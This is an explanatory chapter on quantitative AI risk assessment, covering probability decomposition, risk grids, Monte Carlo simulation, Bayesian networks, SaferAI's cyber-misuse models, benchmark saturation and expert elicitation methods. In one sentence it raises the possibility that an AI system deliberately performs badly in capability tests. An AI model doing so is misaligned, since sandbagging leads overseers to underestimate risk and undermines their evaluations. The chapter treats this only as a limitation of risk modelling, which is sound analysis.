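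To estimate the likelihood, assessors divide a scenario into steps. A simplified version for misuse looks like this.

```
P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists)
                    × P(someone misuses it, if it exists)
                    × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)
```

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. In an invented case, criminals use a new model for a fraud that costs its victims $300 million. The assessors think there is a 50% chance that the model is capable enough, a 10% chance that someone uses it this way within the year, and a 4% chance that the fraud succeeds on this scale. The product is 0.2%, or 1 in 500, which is likelihood level 6. With a severity of 2, the risk level is 4.

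Dividing the estimate into steps makes it easier to find evidence for each one. If testers got past a model's safety filter in 30% of their attempts, assessors could use that figure as partial evidence of how likely someone is to get past the filter. A colleague who disagrees with the result can also point to the step she doubts.

The framework addresses the problem of the 50 letters by requiring a time frame, such as one or five years, and having assessors consider how many opportunities for harm will arise within it. A 0.025% chance of harm per letter becomes a near certainty of harm over the year's 200,000 letters. Assessors still have to specify whether the harm is one lost payment or the total for all 50 claimants.

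### The report card

The assessors enter their estimates, reasons and assumptions in a spreadsheet, which produces a report card. For each part of the hazard search, the card shows the highest risk level of any scenario so that a long list of minor risks can't dilute a serious one. It also shows the highest level overall and groups the results under six kinds of damage to society, such as governance breakdown. A separate grid counts the scenarios in each cell, and a log records the reasoning.

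Team members first estimate separately, then discuss large differences. If they still disagree, the framework uses the highest estimate. This guards against underestimating a risk, but it also lets one very cautious person determine the result, and a larger team will tend to give the same risk a higher level.

The highest level also doesn't reflect how many scenarios share it. If ten independent scenarios each have a 1 in 200 chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is almost 5%. At severity level 2, each scenario has a risk level of 4, so the card's summary is also 4, although a 5% chance of the same harm would have a risk level of 5.

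### What remains subjective

The wider bands make a small disagreement less likely to change the result, but disagreements about new risks are often large. In the fraud example, if the probability of the last step could be anywhere from 0.4% to 40%, the likelihood ranges from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50, and the risk level from 3 to 5. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that people struggle to distinguish between very low probabilities, and that other assessors may not reproduce the levels exactly.

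The reference examples are meant to help with this, but several are misplaced. The table lists rolling a double six three times in a row among events with odds of 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, when the true odds are 1 in 46,656. Two poker hands also seem to be swapped, and no band covers odds between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion. In the severity table, the $40 billion for level 4 is probably a misprint for $400 billion, since the lower levels and level 5 all list $10 million of damage per death. These errors are easy to correct, but if left in place they could mislead an assessor who relies on the examples.

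The severity table also involves value judgements. It rates one death, $10 million in damage and 300 people out of work for a year as equally severe. Someone who disagrees with that equivalence will also disagree with the risk levels, even if the probabilities are accurate. The table has no column for violations of people's rights.

Cox's objection also applies, because the result is still a grid. A 1 in 2,000 chance of two million deaths has a risk level of 5. A 1 in 50 million chance of 600 million deaths has a risk level of 6, although its expected death toll is 12, compared with 1,000 for the first risk. Some people would defend giving extra weight to global catastrophes, but then the weight should be stated openly so that others can argue about it.

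There is little evidence so far of how the framework performs in practice. Specialists who reviewed it liked the division into steps and the requirement to document uncertainty, and asked for exercises to help assessors calibrate their judgements. According to the PRA for AI website, the current release is an early test version from November 2024, and a detailed case study is planned.

Assessors can avoid some of these problems by keeping the figures they had before they chose a band. In the fraud example, they had estimated odds of 1 in 500 and damage of $300 million. A risk level of 4 is useful for sorting a long list, but if the report to the board contains only the 4, the board can't compare the risk with the cost of a safeguard.

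## Building a numerical model of a risk

An assessor who wants to keep real units can multiply the figures instead of sorting them into bands. The result is a numerical model, a formula that combines estimates of the parts of a risk into an estimate of the harm. If the agency wants to know the yearly cost of letters that fail to mention a document the claimant has to send, its model could fit on one line.

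```
200,000 letters × 1% wrong × 10% missed by the caseworker
                × 25% causing a loss × £400 per loss
= 50 claimants and £20,000 a year
```

These 50 people are among the 200 claimants the agency expects to lose money each year. They lose more than most, so they account for two-thirds of the £30,000 total.

The 1% and 10% figures are uncertain estimates from a small trial. The agency thinks that between 0.5% and 3% of drafts could have this error, and that caseworkers could miss between 5% and 40% of the errors. The yearly cost is £5,000 if both figures are at their lowest and £240,000 if both are at their highest. That range is too wide to be much use to a board. It is also misleading, because the cost reaches either end only if both inputs are at the same extreme.

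### Monte Carlo simulation

Monte Carlo simulation estimates how likely different costs are. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the cost, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. If 500 of the 10,000 results are above some figure, the model gives a 5% chance that the cost will exceed it.

A probability distribution sets how often the computer picks each value. One simple choice is the PERT distribution, which requires only a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. Its average is the lowest value, plus four times the most likely, plus the highest, all divided by six. For the share of errors that caseworkers miss, this gives (5 + 4 × 10 + 40) / 6, or about 14%. The average is well above the most likely value of 10% because the true figure could be much higher than 10% but only a little lower.

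| | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Best guesses multiplied together | £20,000 |
| Median of the simulation | About £31,000 |
| Average of the simulation | About £35,000 |
| Middle 90% of results | About £12,000 to £74,000 |
| Lowest and highest possible | £5,000 to £240,000 |

In almost four runs out of five, the cost is above £20,000. The agency's arithmetic was correct, but multiplying the most likely value of each input doesn't give the typical result when the inputs have more room to rise than to fall. Many risk estimates have inputs like this, so a single figure built from best guesses will often be too low.

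The simulation adds no evidence, so if the agency chose its limits badly, the £12,000 and the £74,000 are wrong too. The simulation also kept the 25% and the £400 fixed, although neither is certain. Letting them vary would widen the range. The model covers only scattered errors, so the faulty update needs a separate scenario.

A sensitivity analysis shows which input matters most. If the agency changes only the error rate, from 0.5% to 3%, the cost rises from £10,000 to £60,000. If it changes only the share of errors that caseworkers miss, from 5% to 40%, the cost rises from £10,000 to £80,000. The share missed therefore contributes somewhat more to the spread, and the agency would learn more by planting errors in live drafts than by rereading the model's output. If that test narrowed the share missed to between 8% and 12%, the highest possible cost would fall from £240,000 to £72,000.

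### When errors and missed checks go together

The formula assumes that a caseworker is equally likely to miss an error in any letter. In practice, cases that are hard for the language model may also be hard for the caseworker. Suppose one letter in ten concerns a complicated case.

| | Letters | Wrong drafts | Share missed | Wrong letters sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cases | 180,000 | 900 (0.5%) | 7% | 63 |
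| Complicated cases | 20,000 | 1,100 (5.5%) | 37% | 407 |
| All | 200,000 | 2,000 (1%) | | 470 |

The overall error rate is still 1%. If the agency planted errors evenly across all its letters, caseworkers would still miss 10% of those errors. Both inputs to the formula are correct, yet the agency sends out 470 wrong letters instead of 200, and the yearly cost is £47,000 instead of £20,000.

Inputs can also move in opposite directions. Caseworkers who see an error every hour stay alert, while those who see one a month may stop looking. A high error rate would then go with a low share of missed errors, and the two would partly cancel out. An agency that believed this could set the simulation to pair high values of one input with low values of the other, which would narrow the range of results. Assuming independence is therefore not cautious in itself, and the assessor has to consider in which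 direction the inputs are likely to be linked.

### SaferAI's six steps

Analysts can also break the risk of terrorist plots or cyberattacks into parts and multiply the estimates for each part, although they can't recheck 20,000 cases. In December 2025 SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a procedure for doing this. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes six steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies them to cyberattacks.

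The analysts begin by choosing scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The categories in the methodology paper allow 560 combinations. For the cyber study, the team kept scenarios that were common in the past, realistic and likely to change with AI, and dropped near-duplicates. This left nine, ranging from an amateur who sends fraudulent emails to a state that steals defence secrets.

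In the second step, they build a risk model for each scenario from four factors.

```
Expected yearly damage = number of attackers
                       × attempts per attacker per year
                       × probability that an attempt succeeds
                       × damage per successful attempt
```

In an invented example, 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $200,000 of damage, for a total of $4 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by a fifth, the total would roughly double, to $8.3 million, although no single increase looks alarming.

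The analysts then break down the probability of success by the steps an attacker has to complete, using a public catalogue called MITRE ATT&CK. They estimate the chance of completing each step, assuming the attacker has completed the one before, and multiply the results. Five steps with an 80% chance each give an overall chance of 33%, and raising each to 90% gives 59%. Where an attacker needs only one of two methods to work, the analysts multiply the chances of failure. If two independent methods have a 30% and a 20% chance of working, both fail 56% of the time, so at least one works 44% of the time. The analysts avoid using very small steps, partly because experts may imagine a different kind of attack at each step, and the product would then not be the probability of any attack that could really happen.

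The third step is to estimate a baseline, which is the risk if attackers had no useful AI. The team bases it on incident data and past cases, and a specialist reviews each figure. To test whether such reviews work, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, though the test involved only one reviewer and deliberate errors.

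Next, they pick key risk indicators, which are measurable signs of what an AI system can do. The cyber study considered more than 20 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, and chose Cybench, which has 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. The team wanted benchmarks that other researchers trusted, with tasks it could rank by difficulty and top scores still well below the maximum. Neither benchmark tests an AI system's ability to deceive people, so the estimates for the part of an attack that involves deception are based on tests of other abilities.

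The fifth step estimates uplift. For each factor, experts estimate what its value would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty. Repeating the question for about five tasks links the benchmark to the factor, so a new AI system's score can be converted into a risk estimate. Nine human experts did this for one scenario, ransomware against small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, a language model generated the estimates in the role of five invented experts.

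Finally, the analysts combine all the factors in a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run uses one expert's estimates for every factor. An expert who expects AI to help attackers a lot probably expects this at every step, and mixing experts within a run would hide that.

### What the nine cyber models found

The study compared the baseline with the best AI systems of October 2025, which solved 55% of the Cybench tasks and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. Expected yearly damage was higher with AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and the increase was largest in the scenario where an amateur sends fraudulent emails. Damage was higher still for a hypothetical AI system that solves every task in both benchmarks. The increase showed no clear pattern by attacker skill, and none of the four factors explained most of it across the scenarios.

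The two decreases were in state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues give two explanations. The simulated specialists thought that the AI tools of the time would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They also tended to give narrower and more even ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average even when no one expects a decrease.

The PERT formula shows how this happens. Suppose the baseline for some quantity is most likely 10 but could be anything from 5 to 40, which gives an average of 14.2. A simulated specialist then estimates that AI would raise the most likely value to 11, with a range of 8 to 14. The average falls by 22%, to 11, even though the most likely value rose by 10%. At least part of the reported decrease may therefore come from how the simulated specialists express uncertainty, so the decrease is weak evidence that AI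 makes state espionage less damaging.

The size of the increases depends heavily on who makes the estimates. Both human and simulated specialists assessed ransomware against small businesses, and the humans expected much larger increases, with a gap that could exceed a factor of ten. The humans' results were also very lopsided, with more than three-quarters of the runs falling below the average. A headline figure for "expected damage" then depends mostly on a few extreme runs.

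In nearly all the scenarios, the range of results also widened as the AI systems became more capable. That is reasonable, since in late 2025 nobody had seen attackers use a system that could solve every task.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions at this stage and consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which defences to improve first. Even the comparisons need care. In the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated specialists roughly agreed with the humans about probabilities, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If they did the same in the other eight scenarios, those models would understate how much AI adds to the number and cost of attacks. Anyone using them to choose defences would then give too much weight to measures that lower an attack's chance of success.

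### Bayesian networks

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using a Bayesian network to show how capabilities, attackers and defences together determine whether a risk crosses a limit. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each point represents something uncertain and each arrow shows that one thing affects the probability of another. Each point has a table that gives its probability for every combination of the things that affect it.

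The complicated letters are a small example. One arrow runs from "the case is complicated" to "the draft is wrong", and another to "the caseworker misses the error". With the figures from the earlier table, the network gives 470 wrong letters a year, because it includes complicated cases as a shared cause of errors and missed checks.

An analyst can also use the network to reason backwards from an error to its likely cause. Only 10% of letters concern complicated cases, but if a wrong letter has reached a claimant, the chance that her case was complicated is 407 out of 470, or 87%. The agency could therefore cover most of the errors that now get through by giving a second check to the tenth of its letters that concern complicated cases, an option the one-line formula does not reveal.

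New evidence changes the probabilities throughout the network. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations, and using a larger number when the expert is more confident. Suppose a manager believes that caseworkers miss 10% of errors, and the agency counts this estimate as 50 imaginary errors, 5 of them missed. The agency then tests caseworkers by planting 50 errors, and they miss 15. The combined estimate is that they miss 20 errors out of 100, or 20%. The manager's estimate matters less as test results accumulate.

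SaferAI also represents its scenarios as Bayesian networks, so the two approaches are similar, but SaferAI's networks include less. Each network follows one attack from start to finish, and each step depends only on the step before it and on the benchmark score. That is enough to calculate the overall chance of success. But Murray and colleagues note that their networks can't be used to answer other questions, such as how likely one step is to succeed given that a different one succeeded. A fuller network could be used to answer them, and it could include defences that respond to several kinds of attack.

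The fuller network needs many more numbers. If three yes-or-no conditions affect an outcome, the outcome's table needs a probability for each of eight combinations. With ten conditions it needs 1,024, more than any panel of experts could estimate carefully. The analyst has to leave out arrows or fill in the table with a rule, and either choice brings back some of the simplification that the network was meant to avoid.

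Standard Bayesian networks can't contain loops either, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge in their later paper on open problems. At the agency, a run of errors makes caseworkers more careful, fewer errors get through, and the caseworkers eventually relax again. Attackers and defenders respond to each other similarly. An analyst can represent these loops by making a copy of the network for each month and drawing arrows from one month to the next, but every copy adds probabilities to estimate.

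Jackson and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks to Monte Carlo simulation partly because simulations typically need established historical data. SaferAI runs simulations on expert estimates, which suggests that this objection is too strong. A network describes how the parts of a risk are connected, and a simulation is one way to calculate the result, so the two can be used together, as SaferAI does. A network needs data or judgement as much as a simulation does. In their case study on phishing, Jackson and colleagues point out that industry reports may exaggerate the threat because the companies that write them sell protection against it.

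### What the numbers make possible

The best argument for a numerical model is that other people can correct it more easily than a rating such as "low". If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and yearly figures show no such increase, someone has to review the estimates. Backtesting makes the same kind of comparison with past events. An expert who thinks AI helps with one step of an attack much less than the model assumes can also change that number and see whether the conclusion still holds.

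Comparison, the other main benefit, doesn't always require accurate totals. Jackson and colleagues describe two risk models that give different estimates of yearly damage but the same ranking of three safeguards. If the models rest on really different assumptions, a decision-maker can have some confidence in the ranking. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend building several models, as weather forecasters do, and treating any difference in their results as a clue to which assumption matters.

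A simpler method would be to describe an AI system to specialists and ask them how much damage it will do each year. Their answers might well be better than the formula's, because they can allow for effects it leaves out, such as criminals switching to a type of attack once it becomes profitable. Multiplying ten estimates can also compound their errors. But if two specialists answered $50 million and $5 billion, nobody could tell where in their reasoning they disagreed. A sensible compromise is to ask for both a direct answer and the estimates for the formula, and to investigate if the two results are far apart.

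### Missing scenarios, linked inputs and scarce data

The nine scenarios cover only a small part of all possible cyberattacks, so adding up their damage would not give the total risk. Murray and colleagues say they had to cover a narrower range of attacks to make the scenarios detailed enough to estimate. Their selection also favours attacks that have happened before, so it could miss a kind of attack that only AI makes possible. They accept this for a forecast of the next 12 months because they think new kinds of attack will probably remain a small share of the risk. For a rare catastrophe, new kinds of attack may make up most of the risk.

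Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods in effect produce lower bounds. A lower bound can show that a risk is serious, but not that it is small enough to accept.

Some of SaferAI's assumptions, however, tend to raise its estimates. The cyber models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system, although safeguards may stop some of them, and that defenders don't improve their defences in response. The estimate for any one scenario could therefore be too high while the list of scenarios is too short, so it isn't safe to treat the sum as a lower bound.

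Dependence between inputs is harder to handle in these models than in the agency's. Five inputs form 10 pairs that might be linked, and ten inputs form 45. Most current models assume that none of these pairs are linked. Jackson and colleagues think this assumption is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at one part of an attack is usually good at others.

Correlation between factors can change an estimate substantially. Suppose damage is the product of four factors, and AI either leaves each one unchanged or triples it, with equal probability. If the factors are independent, damage rises 16-fold on average. But if one underlying ability determines all four, damage either stays the same or rises 81-fold, and the average is 41-fold. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would underestimate the average by more than half and put the chance of an 81-fold rise at 1 in 16 instead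 of 1 in 2.

SaferAI's method allows for some of this, because every estimate depends on a benchmark score and each run uses one expert's figures throughout. It doesn't link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although more people would presumably try an attack that had become easier. Murray and colleagues also point out that all the models will understate the risk at once if the tests fail to show what an AI system can do, or if the system deliberately performs badly in them.

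The data behind the baseline are also poor, because criminals don't publish their failures and companies often keep quiet about attacks to protect their reputations. Researchers therefore see an incomplete record made up mostly of successes. The baseline will also become harder to update as attackers start to use AI routinely, because fewer new incidents will show what they could have done without it.

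Even a good estimate of average damage can obscure the largest losses. SaferAI's experts describe how unsure they are about the average damage from an attack, not how much damage varies between attacks. If one attack in a thousand causes half of all the damage, an expert thinking of a typical case may not account for it. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling these extreme losses separately.

### What happens when an indicator reaches its ceiling

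SaferAI's models convert benchmark scores into risk, so they stop working properly once a benchmark is saturated, meaning that AI systems solve almost all of its tasks. If two systems solve all 40 puzzles in a benchmark, the model assigns them the same risk, even if one is far more capable.

Cybench is probably close to this point. Scores rose from roughly 10% to 82% in about 18 months, according to *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), which cites 2025 work by the security company Irregular. AI systems have improved a lot since then. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study from October that uses the hard version of Cybench, reports that newer systems are approaching the maximum on the easier benchmarks in its collection.

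BountyBench left models much more room to improve, with a top score of 12.5% in SaferAI's study, but no score from late 2026 appears to be public. Attention seems to have moved to other tests. The cybersecurity section of *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (August 2026) lists the best reported scores on four benchmarks, and neither Cybench nor BountyBench is among them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol leads or shares the lead on all four, with 93 on CVE-Bench and about 84 on CyberGym, but only 35 on ExploitGym with six hours per task.

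This affects the cyber models unevenly. SaferAI linked some factors to Cybench and others to BountyBench. Once an AI system solves every Cybench task, the factors linked to Cybench can't rise any further, even if later systems are more capable. The factors linked to BountyBench could still rise, but only if someone runs the test and publishes the result. A developer who took the October 2025 estimates as current would be assessing a much weaker AI system than the ones now on the market. The models also include estimates for a system that solves every task. Those estimates may now be more relevant, but the human specialists were least sure about them.

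Replacing a saturated benchmark requires new expert estimates, because the existing ones concern particular tasks. The experts would have to judge a new set of tasks and say what each implies for every factor, which would mean about 50 estimates from each expert for the ransomware scenario alone. The new benchmark might soon become saturated too. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites an analysis by Akhtar and colleagues, which found that 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks were already highly saturated. Among the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were highly saturated.

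One possible remedy is to tie the risk model to a general scale of difficulty instead of a single benchmark. The October study places tasks from several benchmarks on a common scale, so the harder tasks can still distinguish an AI system that has solved all the easy ones from its rivals. Modellers could then add new tests without rebuilding the risk model. Experts would still have to judge what the hardest tasks imply about real attacks, and they would need to do so before AI systems had solved those tasks too.

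## Obtaining and combining expert estimates

Numerical models of risk often need figures that nobody has measured. The agency can plant errors in its drafts to find out how many the caseworkers miss, but it has no record of how often the supplier's updates go badly wrong. A model of AI-assisted cyberattacks has dozens of gaps like this. Expert elicitation is a structured way of filling them with specialists' estimates. Without the structure, experts asked "how likely is a bad update?" will interpret the question differently, and the most confident person will probably decide the result.

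### Choosing the experts and the question

Suppose the agency wants to know the chance that, within a year, a faulty update causes more than 10,000 claimants to lose money. It could ask an engineer who knows how the supplier releases updates, a consultant who has run a similar system elsewhere, and a caseworker who knows what her colleagues would notice. Three engineers from the same company would probably share blind spots. The supplier's staff know a lot, but they have a reason to give a low number, so the agency might collect facts from them and leave the estimates to others.

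The question has to specify any conditions, as well as an event and a period. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had language models play experts on ransomware. The instructions listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. When asked about the size of the payment, most of the simulated experts started from the product of the two figures, $165,000, although the intended figure was $550,000. Rewording the question removed most of the discrepancy with human answers.

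Each expert then gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the first two. Asking for the extremes first discourages experts from settling on one number and adding a little on either side. Letting them choose their own confidence level also seems to reduce overconfidence, but the analyst then has to convert the ranges to a common level. If the engineer's best guess is 1%, with a range of 0.5% to 3% and 60% confidence, the analyst can multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60 to get a rough 90% range of 0.25% to 4%.

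### IDEA, Delphi and Cooke's method

The IDEA protocol is named after its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert studies the evidence and makes a private estimate with reasons. The experts then see one another's answers, discuss them with a facilitator, and each make a second private estimate. The analyst combines the second estimates by calculation. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test arguments. The experts don't have to agree at the end.

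In a classical Delphi survey, a method the RAND research organisation developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately. A facilitator collects their written answers and reasons, sends everyone an anonymous summary and asks for revised answers, usually until opinions settle. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior expert to disagree with a famous one, and the method works with hundreds of people. But a misunderstanding that a brief conversation would clear up can last for several rounds, and answers may converge only because people drift towards the middle. A three-round study typically takes three to four months.

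In Roger Cooke's method, published in 1991, experts answer the real questions and also test questions to which only the analyst knows the answers. The agency might ask how many letters about one benefit needed correcting last year. An expert gets more weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the true answers as often as they should. Suppose one expert's 90% ranges contain the true answer to nine out of ten test questions, and another's to only five. Ranges that deserved 90% confidence would contain five or fewer of the ten answers only about once in 600 attempts, so the second expert would get almost no weight, however distinguished.

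Abigail Colson and Cooke reported in 2017 that these weights usually did better than equal weights on test questions held back for checking. Weighting sometimes changes little, as in a 2019 study of melting ice sheets, where the weighted and unweighted medians for 2050 under high warming were close. Relevant test questions are hard to find for AI. An expert who knows how many companies reported ransomware attacks last year may have no special insight into what criminals will do with a model that doesn't exist yet.

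### When the average and the median differ

The agency's three invented experts might give these first answers.

| | Lowest | Highest | Best guess | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 0.5% | 3% | 1% | 60% |
| Consultant | 1% | 5% | 2% | 80% |
| Caseworker | 10% | 50% | 30% | 70% |

The average of the best guesses is 11% and the median is 2%. If a faulty update would cost £3 million, the expected loss is £330,000 a year using the average and £60,000 using the median. If the caseworker had said 60%, the average would have risen to 21%, while the median would have stayed at 2%.

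The average makes sense if the agency considers each expert equally likely to be right, because there is then a one-in-three chance that the risk is 30%. The median is safer if an extreme answer is probably a mistake. The agency should find out why the caseworker's answer is so high before it chooses. She may have counted every update that causes errors, including those her colleagues would catch within a day. If she then changes her answer to 4%, the average is 2.3%, and it hardly matters whether the agency uses the average or the median.

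She could also be right. Perhaps she knows that caseworkers learn new rules by reading the model's drafts, so a mistake that appears in every letter would look normal to them. In that case the other two should move their estimates towards hers, and taking the median of the first answers would have discarded the most useful information anyone had.

### The Cybench pilot

In early 2025, Murray and colleagues used the IDEA protocol to estimate the chance that a criminal group succeeds at one step of a cyberattack, creating and deploying malware against a large company. Professional forecasters had put this chance at 25% without AI. The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five puzzles from the Cybench benchmark, in order of difficulty. For each puzzle, the experts assumed it was the hardest the group's AI model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to make a first estimate, five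 to discuss it and two and a half to revise it.

The estimates suggested a 30–35% chance with the models of that time and a 40–65% chance with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. AI systems have since come close to solving all of Cybench, so the second range is now the relevant one. It applies only to attackers who can get past a model's safeguards and whose phishing has already worked.

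Of the 20 experts invited, seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of them because they had misread the questions. The remaining five had worked in two separate groups. Their final answers for the three hardest puzzles show how much the groups differed.

| Time the fastest human team needed | Group A | Group B | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% | 35% | 32% |
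| 4 hours 4 minutes | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% | 48% | 55% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% | 58% | 70% |

The experts' answers for the hardest puzzle averaged 58%, but no expert gave an answer near that figure. Group A reasoned that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model with that skill would help them a great deal. Group B thought that real malware involves many connected problems that isolated puzzles leave out, and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

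The discussions brought people's answers closer together within each group but not between the two groups. For the second-hardest puzzle, Group A's first answers ranged from 40% to 60% and its final answers from 55% to 60%. If the five had been in a single group, they might have converged on one view, and the disagreement would have been much harder to see. Agreement among people who have just heard the same arguments is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

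Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and the time short. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate with each puzzle because the puzzles got harder. Others asked how good the victim's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once, any of which could change the estimate. The researchers concluded that more puzzles of the same kind wouldn't help, and recommended tests closer to real attacks, such as trials that compare people working with and without a model.

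### Nine human experts and five simulated ones

Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists for their later model of ransomware attacks on small businesses, and nine agreed to take part. The nine gave all four IDEA numbers in each of two rounds over weeks or months, with an online workshop between the rounds. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, led the discussion.

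The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. They also differed in how they expressed uncertainty. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has some reason to give a wider range. The correlation between that distance and the width of the range was as high as 0.8 for some experts but only 0.08 for one. An analyst who had collected only final numbers could easily have missed two other problems. One answer was a third of the baseline figure, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline, and another expert gave the same estimate for all five tasks in a set, from the easiest to the hardest.

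The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the five simulated experts. Their probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities were much lower. Their estimates were closer to one another than the humans' were. They sometimes gave a lower estimate of how much an AI system would help attackers when it could solve a harder task, even though, under the instructions, it could solve all the easier ones too. Unlike the humans' estimates, theirs did not become less certain for more capable systems.

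### Testing simulated panels

Lorenz and Fritz looked for ways to check simulated experts when the true value of the quantity being estimated is unknown. They gave panels of five simulated experts the scores of various AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks, held back one score at a time and asked the panel to estimate it. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true scores was between 0.91 and 0.98. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for averaging the scores the panel could see. When they hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation became negative on two of the three benchmarks, so the estimates depended on knowledge of the agents.

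This is good evidence that a language model can predict benchmark scores, but weaker evidence that it can predict how many criminals will launch attacks, because the panels had no record of similar cases for that question. The simulated experts were also overconfident. Their plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

The comparison with human panels gave mixed results. On the pilot's questions, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by 5 percentage points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by almost 17. GPT-5.1's agreement with Group A doesn't show that its estimates were accurate, because Group B may have been right. In the ice-sheet study, the human median for sea-level rise by 2050 under high warming was 120 mm, while both models gave about 65 mm. For 2300, one model's median was 2.6 times the other's.

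The invented personalities made little difference to the estimates. Before discussion, estimates on the ransomware questions differed by 2.4 percentage points between characters played by the same model, and by 4.8 points when different models played the same character. After discussion, these differences were 0.5 and 4.4 points. Five characters played by one model are therefore more like one expert than five, and an analyst who wants a second opinion would do better to use a different model.

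Simulated panels may be most useful because they are easy to repeat. When Lorenz and Fritz added newer observations of the ice sheets, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. An agency could run a simulated panel first to find ambiguous questions and the estimates that most affect the result, then have its human experts focus on those.

### MIT's survey of 272 experts

A much larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used a three-round Delphi survey in late 2025. Its 272 participants, from 37 countries, rated the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, each assessing only risks in their own field. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, so 15 points on the top level meant a 15% chance of catastrophe within five years. In later rounds, participants saw the spread of answers and other people's anonymous reasons, and could revise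 their own answers.

If governments and companies added no new safeguards, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With "pragmatic" safeguards, it was at least 5% for all 24 and stayed above 10% for the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | No new safeguards | 95% interval for the average | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
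| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

#### What counts as a catastrophe

The survey's top level, catastrophic, begins at any one of one million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a harm such as "total surveillance state or global loss of privacy". It also includes existential threats, but its threshold is well below the near end of civilisation that many readers will imagine. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion of damage, so it would be catastrophic on the financial scale, although its death toll would put it one level lower.

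The scale's thresholds for its ten kinds of harm don't match well. One million deaths are at the same level as $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. The severity table by Wisakanto and colleagues uses $10 million per death, a hundred times as much. The MIT researchers suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. Two experts who each gave a 15% chance of catastrophe could therefore have been thinking of very different events.

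The written comments show how this can happen. One expert thought that pragmatic safeguards would struggle to keep the cost of discrimination by AI, in areas such as hiring, insurance and loans, below $20 billion a year. Over five years that comes to $100 billion, which counts as catastrophic, but a single year's loss falls into a gap between "severe", which stops at $10 billion, and "catastrophic". The researchers created this gap when they raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion, after learning in a trial run that some risks already caused more damage than that. Another expert asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm beyond what would happen without AI.

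#### Who answered

The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others came through professional networks or volunteered through a public form. People who worry about AI are probably more likely to volunteer, and those who specialise in a risk may be more worried about it than others. About four-fifths of those who gave a region were from Europe or North America. The number of raters varied widely, from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10% with safeguards.

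The participants were specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasts. Earlier research found that subject experts often give much higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. The MIT researchers chose specialists because generalists may not know enough to tell 24 technical risks apart. That is a reasonable choice for ranking risks, but it gives less support to the percentages. The researchers report that the results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but for an estimate of 20% that would allow a true figure of 2%.

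#### What the average hides

The published percentages are averages that weight every expert equally. If 80 of 100 experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 2% and the other 20 put it at 60%, the average is almost 14%, although no expert gave that figure and most gave a much lower one.

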